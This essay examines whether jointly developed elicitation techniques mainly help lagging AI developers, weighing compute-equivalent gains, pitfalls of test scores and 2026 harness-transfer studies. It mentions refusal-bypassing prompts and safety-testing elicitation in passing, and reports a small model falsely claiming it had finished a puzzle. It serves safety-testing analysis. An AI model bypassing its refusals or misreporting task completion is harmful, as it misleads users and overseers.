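# Do jointly developed elicitation techniques chiefly benefit lagging AI developers?

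## What elicitation is and how sharing it could help followers

Capability elicitation means getting an already trained AI model to do as much as it can. An engineer might reword the instructions, give the model a calculator or a web browser, let it try ten times and keep the best attempt, or train it a little further on examples of the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that equates the improvement from such techniques with the improvement from using five to twenty times more training compute. Researchers call this multiplier the compute-equivalent gain.

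The companies that build advanced models are rivals, but they have a reason to share elicitation know-how because nobody can guard against a danger that testing misses. Leading developers already have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report that the three companies had been talking for several weeks about coordinating on safety. A pool is an arrangement in which rival developers share existing elicitation know-how or develop new techniques together. A leader is a developer whose best model is at the frontier, and a follower is one whose best model is behind it. Techniques that improve a safety test also tend to improve a product, so a pool might give followers something they can sell, and it might benefit them more than it benefits leaders.

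### The model and what surrounds it

The base model is the trained model that an engineer starts from. Many researchers use the term only for a model fresh from pretraining, its first and largest round of training, but the wider sense is more useful here because people also apply elicitation techniques to finished models. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and tools, describes a model on its own as taking in text and putting out text, with no memory between calls. It can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request.

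The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory, instructions and checks, feeds results back to it, and controls when it stops. Some engineers call all or part of the harness a scaffold. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently because their harnesses differ.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the difference. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move seven disks, you move the top six out of the way, shift the largest, and then move the six back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so seven disks take 127 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, includes a case in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to write out all 127 moves unaided. Its first 22 moves were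 legal, but the 23rd put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. After forty more invalid moves, its answer ended at move 63 with the claim that every disk had reached the target peg.

Now suppose the same model, with no changes to the model itself, runs in a harness with a Python interpreter, a tool for running short programs. The model no longer has to keep track of the disks and only has to write the rule above as a program of a few lines, a common exercise in programming courses. The harness runs the program and pastes the 127 moves into the model's text, and the model passes them on as its answer.

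*From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without a code interpreter on 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems. The interpreter raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the written reasoning got worse. The remaining mistakes were less often arithmetic slips and more often faulty logic or unjustified assumptions. A tool helps most with the tasks it does well, so how much a harness adds depends partly on what the base model was bad at.

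Light fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. The engineer trains it on a modest number of further examples, which adjusts its parameters towards behaviour it could already produce some of the time. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter essay, compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a chassis and an engine, then makes the car much faster by working on its aerodynamics. The essay's example is OLMoE Instruct, an openly released model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 through better late-stage training, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

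People disagree about where elicitation stops and teaching starts. Some late-stage training does give a model new skills, as Interconnects concedes, but it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. The word "light" sets only a rough boundary, and anyone drafting the terms of a pool would have to define it more exactly.

### Why a safety tester needs the strongest techniques

A safety test is meant to establish the most a model could do if someone misused it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse the model. If a hundred full-time contractors who can prompt the model, build harnesses for it and fine-tune it cannot get it to do a dangerous task, then a lone terrorist probably can't either. The argument depends on comparing the two groups' labour and skill, and it fails if an outsider has a technique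 that the testers lack.

Publication helps with that, since testers read the same papers as everyone else. It also creates a problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Better harnesses and fine-tuning methods keep appearing after release, so a model that was safe when tested may not stay safe. This has happened with capabilities in general. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, reports numerous cases in which people drew out abilities that nobody had seen in a model before, sometimes long after its release.

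The European Union's voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. The code defines state of the art as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. A follower that signs must therefore elicit at the forefront even if its model is not there, and it may well not know how. The code also mentions the efficiency of sharing evaluation methods, which comes close to suggesting that developers pool them.

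Actual testing has often fallen short of this. In an early draft guide from the days of GPT-4, METR, which tests models for dangerous autonomy, hoped that a small, experienced team could elicit a model's abilities reasonably well within a month, but warned that the result might still be an underestimate. A former OpenAI employee complained in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. Since elicitation could take a skilled team a month per model, several companies might reasonably want to split the work.

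Product teams would also want the work that goes into elicitation. The EU code's glossary describes elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities" in order to measure them. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "capability enhancing techniques" and lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, plugins and teams of cooperating model instances. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the term "performance optimisation", according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Any of these descriptions could also appear in a plan for a product launch.

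Elicitation techniques for safety testing and those with commercial value overlap only partly. A prompt that gets a model to discuss pathogens when it would otherwise refuse has little commercial value, while a harness that keeps a model on task through a day of programming has a great deal. Developers who pooled only the pathogen prompts would gain little commercially, but the pool would be hard to limit in this way because testing for dangerous hacking ability also requires a good programming harness. The AI Security Institute wants common elicitation practices across the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities", and doesn't try to separate the two kinds of technique.

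### What "jointly developed" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and they treat followers differently.

In the simplest form of sharing, members pool the techniques they already know. If a leader knows forty useful tricks and a follower knows thirty, with twenty-five in common, both end up knowing forty-five, so the follower gains fifteen and the leader five. Such pooling almost by definition favours whoever knew less. That need not be the company with the weaker model, since a follower that has spent years getting the most out of a modest model might have plenty to teach. A trick tuned to the leader's model may also be worthless on the follower's.

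Members can also invent techniques that none of them had. They all then get the technique at the same time, and how much each benefits depends on how much its base model gains and whether it can afford to run the technique. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who works on AI policy, cites the European Union's view that joint research does most good when the partners bring complementary skills. That suggests real gains for leaders as well. But a leader gives up the chance to keep the technique to itself for a while, which it could have done if its own staff had found it alone.

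The last arrangement is to publish the result openly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published a guide that includes elicitation practices in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute has published its own checklist. Publication reaches every follower, as well as hobbyists, academics and the misusers testers are trying to stay ahead of. If a pool publishes promptly, its members gain little more than early access.

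How much a follower benefits therefore depends on whether it is in the pool. Members get the techniques early and can ask the people who made them how they work. If the pool is closed, a follower outside it gets the techniques only through leaks, departing staff and whatever members eventually publish, and it may lose ground to the followers inside as well as to the leaders. The talks reported in September 2026 were between three leaders, and a pool limited to them would include no followers.

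InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, one of the followers, argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter commentary, points to Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to look for security holes in critical infrastructure. Glasswing's members share technical information, and only they can use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Glasswing mainly restricts access to a model, so it is an imperfect parallel, but a closed elicitation pool would also give its members something that outsiders couldn't get.

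### Diffusion or proliferation

Someone who thinks about markets will tend to see a pool as a way to spread know-how from the companies that have it to those that don't. On this view, fewer teams waste months rediscovering the same harness, and customers get more good products to choose from at lower prices. Felstead recalls that the US antitrust agencies long accepted that collaboration between competitors could bring consumers cheaper goods, more valuable products and faster launches. By this reasoning, the best pool is one that helps followers most, because it works against the concentration that worries competition authorities. The pool's terms would still be subject to legal scrutiny. Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered a harder case, in which rivals agree to slow or coordinate their releases. Most opposed an exemption, and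 many wanted guidance from the agencies.

Someone who thinks about catastrophic risk may see the same transfer as proliferation. More companies would hold models with dangerous abilities, some of them with weaker security or less interest in testing. The leader would have a smaller margin, and so less time to spend on safety before a competitor overtakes it. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even if one laboratory means to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which "pushes all to speed up". On this view, a pool meant to make testing safer could make the race more dangerous by helping followers most.

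The two readings differ on whether a narrower gap is good, but both depend on the pool narrowing the gap, which it might not do. A technique can help the leader as much as the follower, in which case both improve and the gap stays the same. If stronger models make better use of a good harness, the gap grows. The competition authority would then be dealing with a pool that entrenches its strongest members, and someone worried about races would have one less reason to object.

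Which of these happens is an empirical question that depends first on whether a technique developed on one base model also improves another without being adapted. The AI Security Institute calls current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which would make a shared pool of them less valuable to everybody. Yet some harnesses accept any model the user plugs in, while others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are closely tied to their makers' own models, according to Hugging Face.

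Whether sharing chiefly helps followers also depends on whether weaker models gain more from a given technique than strong ones. They might, since a model that loses track of the disks at move 23 of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle would benefit more from a Python interpreter than one that doesn't. But Interconnects argues that bigger base models can absorb a wider range of changes in late-stage training, which would favour the leaders.

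Who benefits also depends on what developers would know without the pool. If the leaders had already worked out most of the pooled techniques, they learn little and the followers learn a lot, unless the followers could have got the same techniques from published guides, open-source harnesses or newly hired staff. In that case the pool adds little to what either group knows, though it may still improve the quality of the tests.

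## How to measure who gains: compute-equivalent gain against test scores

Comparing how much a technique helps two developers takes a unit that means the same thing for both, and points on a test may not. Suppose a new harness raises a leader's model from 95% to 98% on some test and a follower's model from 73% to 88%. The follower gained more points, but the leader could have gained at most five, and the last tasks its model failed may be much harder than the ones the follower's model now passes. Researchers have mostly used training compute as the unit instead. This is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and adding more of it improves models fairly predictably.

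### Pricing a technique in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied this idea to a wide range of techniques when GPT-4 was nine months old. They surveyed "post-training enhancements", which cover much the same ground as elicitation techniques, and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or a web browser.
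- Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples or by asking it to reason step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.
- Scaffolding enhancements are harness programs that structure the model's work and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one to submit.
- Data enhancements produce more or better examples for fine-tuning.

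To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, evaluators score a model trained with compute *C*, first without the technique and then with it. They then estimate *C′*, the compute needed to train a model that would reach the second score without the technique. The gain is *C′* divided by *C*.

Toolformer, one of the surveyed systems, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about twenty times as much compute to train. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than twenty. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though translation software was one of its tools, so the gain was one. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as training the original model.

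Most techniques in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above five, and many had one above twenty, typically for less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, summarized it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The summary's headline gives the range as five to twenty times, which the AI Security Institute also cites, but its text gives five to thirty.

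A technique can take far more compute to run than to set up. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a second copy of a model to grade a hundred candidate answers to each mathematics problem, then submitted the best one. This let a 6-billion-parameter model beat one of 175 billion, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. A safety tester with a few hundred questions could supply that compute, but a lagging developer with millions of customers and little spare hardware probably couldn't, so it would gain less from the technique than the multiplier suggests.

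One of the data enhancements can help only a developer that is behind. Orca, a small model, was trained on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain at about ten, and pointed out that this method can't improve the largest models because it requires a better model as the teacher.

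### Why the estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced the techniques instead of running their own experiments. Those papers, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that favored their techniques, often reported several gains, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest one they could find for each test. They also had to compare models that weren't always trained efficiently. Google's largest PaLM model, for example, was undertrained for its size, which made it too easy for a smaller model with a good prompt to match it.

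This last problem greatly affected the estimates. Using the PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain-of-thought prompting gave a gain of nine or more on several tests. In an appendix to the survey, they repeated the calculation with a newer family of models that they expected to be less undertrained, and the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth it was 0.05, which would imply that the prompt did great harm, even though it had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The conversion failed because, without the prompt, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so more compute appeared to make models worse.

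The conversion can also exaggerate a technique's gain. If extra compute barely raises a test score, any technique that does raise it seems to be worth a vast amount of compute. Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test when it also took a majority vote among its own answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their Minerva estimates were implausibly high.

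Many harnesses have no meaningful compute-equivalent gain. A model on its own can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of training compute would let it match a model in a harness that allows both. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one harness with another instead, but found little data for this. That makes it hard to value a pool of techniques, because good harnesses are among the most useful things developers could share.

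The most important caveat for comparing leaders and followers is that compute-equivalent gain may change with model size. The gain can be measured as how much *more* compute a plain model would need to match the improved one, or how much *less* compute an improved model would need to match the plain one. The two answers agree if the technique is worth the same at every size. But suppose a technique does little for small models and a lot for large ones. A large model with the technique might match a plain model trained with eight times the compute. Yet a developer who trained a smaller model and added the technique to save money might save only half the compute, because the technique helps the smaller model less. Determining who gains therefore requires measuring the multiplier at both the leader's scale and the follower's.

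Davidson and colleagues thought larger models often benefit more from elicitation techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting had helped the bigger PaLM models most, and small versions of Toolformer had struggled to learn to use their tools. Their appendix gives weaker support for an advantage to leading developers, because on most of its tests the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting did not noticeably grow between models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters.

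### What researchers have measured since

METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server or building a simple website. In a basic harness, the version with only pretraining completed 5% of them. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, fine-tuned to follow instructions and call tools, completed 30%. METR judged this improvement comparable to replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

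On these numbers, a developer's own post-training matters far more than anything an outsider adds later, and a pool of harnesses would help less than you would expect from the survey's multipliers. METR warned against relying too much on the exact figures. Its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger, and they had not tried many obvious techniques. They had also developed most of their techniques on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with equal attention. The models are also old now, and a harness may add more to a current model that can work for hours.

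The most important technique since the survey has been reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates its value by fitting an S-shaped curve that links training compute to test scores for a family of ordinary models. The curve is then used to convert a reasoning model's score into an amount of compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain over GPT-4o equivalent to about nine times the training compute. Across several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from one to a hundred times, with a central estimate of ten. For Anthropic's models, the training and the longer thinking time contributed about equally to the gain.

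Epoch AI had too few results to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, so its estimates cover two of the leading developers and none of the companies trying to catch them. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, particularly on how well different techniques combine.

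Better evidence on scale comes from pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. They trained small language models with two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that two changes whose value depended on scale accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured logarithmically. They infer that algorithmic progress has helped smaller developers less than those with more compute.

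Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar split. He and his colleagues tested three improvements that work at any scale, which together were worth about 3.5 times the compute on a small model. Changes that need a large model to show their value can be worth 10 to 50 times the compute or more. But neither study covers elicitation, and Josephson expects prompting and post-training to behave differently. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way from very small models. The two studies make it plausible that a shared technique could be worth twice as much to a leader as to a follower, but they don't show that any elicitation technique is.

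When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the improvements they had tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Davidson and colleagues suspected that elicitation techniques overlap in the same way. If they do, a leader that already uses thirty good techniques would gain less from the next one than a follower that uses five, even if their models were identical.

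### Wider access and a moving frontier

A technique that makes a capability cheaper does so for every developer who has the technique, including the leading one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers get a better model for a given budget, so the largest investors also advance.

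Their illustration has three developers, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some new capability. An improvement in efficiency lets the large investor build one, and for a while nobody else can. A further improvement lets the company build one, and another lets the individual. By then the large investor has even better models, so the capability has spread to all three developers without changing their order.

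Pilz and colleagues add that this fails where performance has a ceiling. Programs for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the best developers almost no room to improve, and in such fields others can catch up. But a small lead can still be worth a great deal where all the value comes from beating an opponent, as in algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit tiny market inefficiencies.

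Their basic model assumes that every developer gets each improvement at the same time. They later drop this assumption because leading developers can hire the best researchers, often discover improvements first and have become reluctant to publish them. This secrecy widens the lead. A pool would move its members back towards equal access, but how much that narrows the lead depends on whether they share existing know-how or invent something new.

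### The same technique in years

The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a leader has five times a follower's *effective* compute, which is compute multiplied by the value of the techniques each developer already uses. Suppose also that both developers' compute grows fivefold every year. The follower will then reach the leader's present position in one year, so the lag is one year. After the two adopt a shared technique, the lag in years is

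log(5 × leader's gain ÷ follower's gain) ÷ log 5.

If the leader and the follower jointly invent a new technique that is worth five times the compute to both, the follower is still one year behind. But it reaches the leader's level from before the collaboration a year earlier than it otherwise would have, while the leader moves on to a level that neither had reached. Somebody worried about proliferation would object to the follower's earlier progress even though the lag is unchanged.

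Now suppose the leader already knew the technique. It gains nothing from the pool, while the follower's effective compute rises fivefold, which takes a year off the lag. If the two have equal hardware, the leader's fivefold lead came entirely from know-how, and the lag vanishes. If the leader also has five times the hardware, its effective lead was 25 times, or two years, and sharing the technique cuts it to one year.

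Real cases will often fall in between. The leader may have a cruder version of the technique, so that the shared one is still worth a twofold increase in compute to the leader and a fivefold increase to the follower. The lead then shrinks from fivefold to twofold, and the lag falls to about 0.43 years, or five months.

The lag can also grow. If the technique is equivalent to eight times as much compute for the leader, because large models make better use of it, and four times as much for the follower, the leader's advantage in effective compute doubles from five times to ten. The lag lengthens by five months to about 1.43 years, even though the follower's model has improved a lot.

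How much a technique changes the lag depends on the ratio between the two developers' gains, not on their size. If a technique gives both developers the equivalent of a hundred times more compute, the lag stays the same. A minor trick that only the follower lacked shortens it slightly.

Converting the change into months also requires a growth rate, which is hard to estimate. The example counts only growth in hardware, but software improves too. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. If the follower's hardware grew fivefold a year and its software improved tenfold, its effective compute would grow fiftyfold, and a fivefold lead would amount to five months instead of a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research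 institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, gives a higher estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and implies that the compute required halves every two months. A shared technique saves followers less time if they are already improving quickly.

### How test scores mislead

Most experiments report percentages of tasks passed, and very few convert these into compute. The trouble with percentages is that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while a test is too hard for a model, quickly when the difficulty is about right, and slowly again once the model passes nearly everything. A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

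share of tasks passed = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)),

where *e* is about 2.718.

Suppose the leader's ability is two units above the follower's, and a shared technique adds one unit to each. Both try the technique on an easy test and then on one six units harder.

| Test | Developer | Without the technique | With it | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Leader | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
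| Easier | Follower | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| Harder | Leader | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| Harder | Follower | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

Both developers gained the same amount of ability, but their point gains differ on each test. The follower gained five times as many points as the leader on the easier test, so anyone who saw only that test would conclude that the technique mainly helps followers. They would conclude the opposite from the harder test, where the leader gained more than six times as many points as the follower. The leader is still two units of ability ahead, and if a unit represents the same multiple of compute everywhere on the scale, the lag hasn't changed either.

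Comparing proportions instead of points doesn't solve the problem. On the harder test, the follower's successes rise 2.7-fold and the leader's 2.5-fold, so the follower seems to have gained slightly more, even though the leader gained more in points. Comparing odds, the ratio of passes to failures, works better because the odds multiply by the same 2.7 in every row of the table. On the easier test, for example, the follower's odds rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1, and the leader's from about 20:1 to about 55:1.

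METR's results show how much the choice of scale can matter. In points, OpenAI's post-training did about three times as much for GPT-4 as METR's harness work. In odds, the post-training multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by about eight and the harness work multiplied them by about 1.4, so it would take roughly six improvements of the harness's size to equal the post-training. Both comparisons are shaky given the margins of error.

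The choice of tasks also matters. METR picked tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models it was testing, and included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved a few of them. It warned that this might exaggerate the differences between agents in that range. A test chosen to suit one developer's model, whether the leader's or the follower's, puts that developer on the steep part of the curve, where a small improvement in ability produces a large rise in score.

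A partial remedy is to use many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical method that puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale, even for models that never took the same tests. They did so because most tests become too easy within a few years, and some within months. With such a scale, a researcher could check whether a technique improved a leader and a follower by the same amount. But the scale treats ability as one quantity, and many techniques help with only some tasks, as Toolformer's tools did with arithmetic but not with translation. Real test scores also depart from the curve the method assumes. For instance, faulty questions can stop even a perfect model from scoring 100%, which would hide part of a leader's gain.

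## Harnesses moved from one model to another

Suppose a leader gives a pool the harness that gets the most out of its own model, and a follower uses it unchanged with a weaker model. The follower benefits only if the harness transfers, meaning that it improves models other than the one it was developed on. There was little evidence on this while engineers built harnesses by hand and rebuilt them for each new model. In 2026 several research groups wrote programs that improve a harness automatically, froze the result and ran other models in it. Each group was presenting its own method, so each had a reason to show that its harness transfers.

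### How a program improves a harness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, describe a program, AHE for short, that edits the harness and leaves the base model alone. It starts from almost nothing: a short prompt and a single tool that lets the model type commands into a computer's command line. From there it can add or change seven kinds of file. These include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each task), the tools, notes that carry over from one task to the next, and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps, for example to stop it from finishing before it has checked its work. Each round goes like this:

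1. The model attempts every task at least twice, and a test script marks each attempt.
2. A second agent reads the records of those attempts, which run to millions of words, and writes a short report on why the model passed or failed each task.
3. A third agent reads the reports and edits the harness. With each edit it writes down the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
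4. The model attempts all the tasks again. The program compares the results with the predictions and undoes the edits that didn't work, file by file.

The editing agent could not alter the test scripts, swap in another model or give the model longer to think, all of which would have been easy ways to raise the score.

Lin and colleagues ran AHE on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its "high" reasoning setting, did the tasks, the diagnosis and the harness editing. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the share of tasks passed from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, OpenAI's own harness, scored 71.9% on the same tasks. Two other hand-built harnesses, Terminus-2 and OpenCode, scored 62.9% and 47.2%, below the bare starting harness, so more elaborate harnesses do not always score higher.

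The editing agent's predictions show how well it understood the effects of its edits. About a third of the fixes it predicted happened, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting harm, anticipating only about one in nine of the tasks that its edits broke.

To find out which edits mattered, Lin and colleagues put the new components into the starting harness one at a time. The notes added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and the middleware 2.2, while the new system prompt, 79 lines of general advice on working carefully, lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3 because several components made the model do the same checks. On the thirty hardest tasks, the notes alone scored 63.3% and the complete harness 53.3%, because the complete harness used up turns on repeated checks.

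### Four harnesses on new models

Lin and colleagues then ran other models in the finished harness and compared each with its own score in the bare one. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. All three come from developers other than OpenAI. GPT-5.4 gained the least, even though the harness was tuned with it. It gained 2.3 points, or about two tasks out of 89, whether it was set to think less or more than it had during the tuning.

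This is probably because AHE had fitted the step and time limits to GPT-5.4 at one setting. When the model thought for longer, it ran out of time more often, and a timeout counted as a failure. A follower can easily reset such limits if it knows they need resetting. The limits also make it harder to compare models, since a quick, light model such as DeepSeek V4 Flash may simply have had time to spare.

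Lin and colleagues suggest that models with more headroom depend more on the harness. Their figures support this only loosely, because Gemini had the most headroom and gained the least of the three. If you compare odds instead of points, to allow for the S-shaped curve, the harness helped GPT-5.4 at its original setting almost exactly as much as it helped DeepSeek, multiplying the odds of success by about one and a half in both cases.

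A more serious problem with these numbers is that the new models took the same 89 tasks that AHE had tuned the harness on, and the notes in the harness came from attempts at those tasks. A hint about how to pass a particular task will help any model that attempts it. The results do show that the harness is not tailored only to GPT-5.4, but some of what transferred may have been knowledge of these particular tasks.

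Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held some tasks back in *MemoHarness*. Their program keeps a record of past attempts with a diagnosis of each. When a new task arrives, it looks up the most similar successes and failures and adjusts the harness, perhaps by supplying more context or adding a planning step. The harness therefore changes a little from task to task, but they did not repeat the search for new models. Six new models used a record that GPT-5.3-Codex had built up.

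All six models improved on Terminal-Bench, with gains ranging from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 points for GLM-5. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.8 points, which includes GPT-5.3-Codex, the model they tuned on. The average is 10.0 points without GPT-5.3-Codex, and 7.4 points if GLM-5 is also excluded.

The test had only 18 tasks, though, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. One task is worth 5.6 points, so a typical gain of about 8 points amounts to a task and a half. Every model improved, which is more reassuring than any single figure, but the results aren't independent because all the models took the same 18 tasks. A harness that happened to suit two or three of those tasks would raise every model's score.

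GPT-4.1 and GLM-5 both started at exactly 50%, so they had the same headroom, but GLM-5 gained six times as much. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have gained little because it was already strong or well adjusted to its basic settings. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4.1 is the oldest model in the group and started level with GLM-5. It seems more likely that an older model makes poorer use of a long record of past attempts, although with so few tasks, luck could also explain much of the gap.

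Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Harness Compass*. They tuned a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, and kept the other 450 for testing. They also tried to stop their program from memorising the tasks by making it reject any edit that named a particular task, a test or a piece of the code under repair. On the 450 test tasks, GPT-5.4 rose from 51.6% to 60.4%. In the same harness, with no further tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. Sonnet had less room to improve, but even when measured in odds, which allows for this, its gain was a little under half of GPT-5.4's.

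Zhang and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning in both models so that it wouldn't hide the harness's effect. A developer selling a reasoning model might gain much less from the harness. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting on the same 500 bug reports, and it solved 75.2% in a bare harness and 75.6% in AHE's, a difference of two tasks. AHE had tuned that harness on Terminal-Bench, which may partly explain the small gain. But extended reasoning can also supply some of what a model would otherwise get from a harness.

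*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a leader sharing with a follower. The researchers' program tuned a harness on Claude Opus 4.6, and they then ran the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in it. The tasks came from GAIA2, which simulates a person's smartphone, and the 300 test tasks involved different simulated people from those used for tuning. Opus's score rose from 53.0% to 62.0% and Haiku's from 30.0% to 35.6%. Measured by the odds of success, Haiku's gain was about two thirds of Opus's. However, both models come from Anthropic and may behave alike in ways that a rival's model would not.

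Park and colleagues also moved harnesses made by two older methods: GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt, and Meta-Harness, which lets a coding agent edit the harness freely. Haiku gained 1.4 points from the first and 0.2 from the second. The same harnesses had added only 1.6 and 0.2 points for Opus, so Haiku's small gains don't show that they transferred poorly.

A weakened version of AutoSaddler is a better example of failed transfer. Normally its diagnosing agent examines the records and the harness code before it proposes a fix. Park and colleagues replaced that with a single quick reading of each failed attempt. The resulting harness still raised Opus's score by 4.8 points, but it lowered Haiku's by 0.8. Both scores varied by three or four points from run to run, so this is only weak evidence. Still, it is what you would expect if a hasty diagnosis produces fixes for one model's mistakes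 instead of for whatever made the task hard.

| Harness made by | Tuned on | Moved to | Gain on the original model (points) | Gain on the new model (points) | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Three models from other developers | 7.3 | 5.1 to 10.1 | The 89 used for tuning |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | 8.4 | 3.8 to 23.3 | 18 new ones |
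| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 450 new ones |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 300 new ones |

When researchers reused their tasks or had very few of them, the new model appeared to benefit from the harness at least as much as the original model did. The two experiments with hundreds of new tasks are the most trustworthy, and they suggest that a new model gets between half and two thirds of the original benefit, though two experiments are limited evidence.

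### Harnesses that improved nothing

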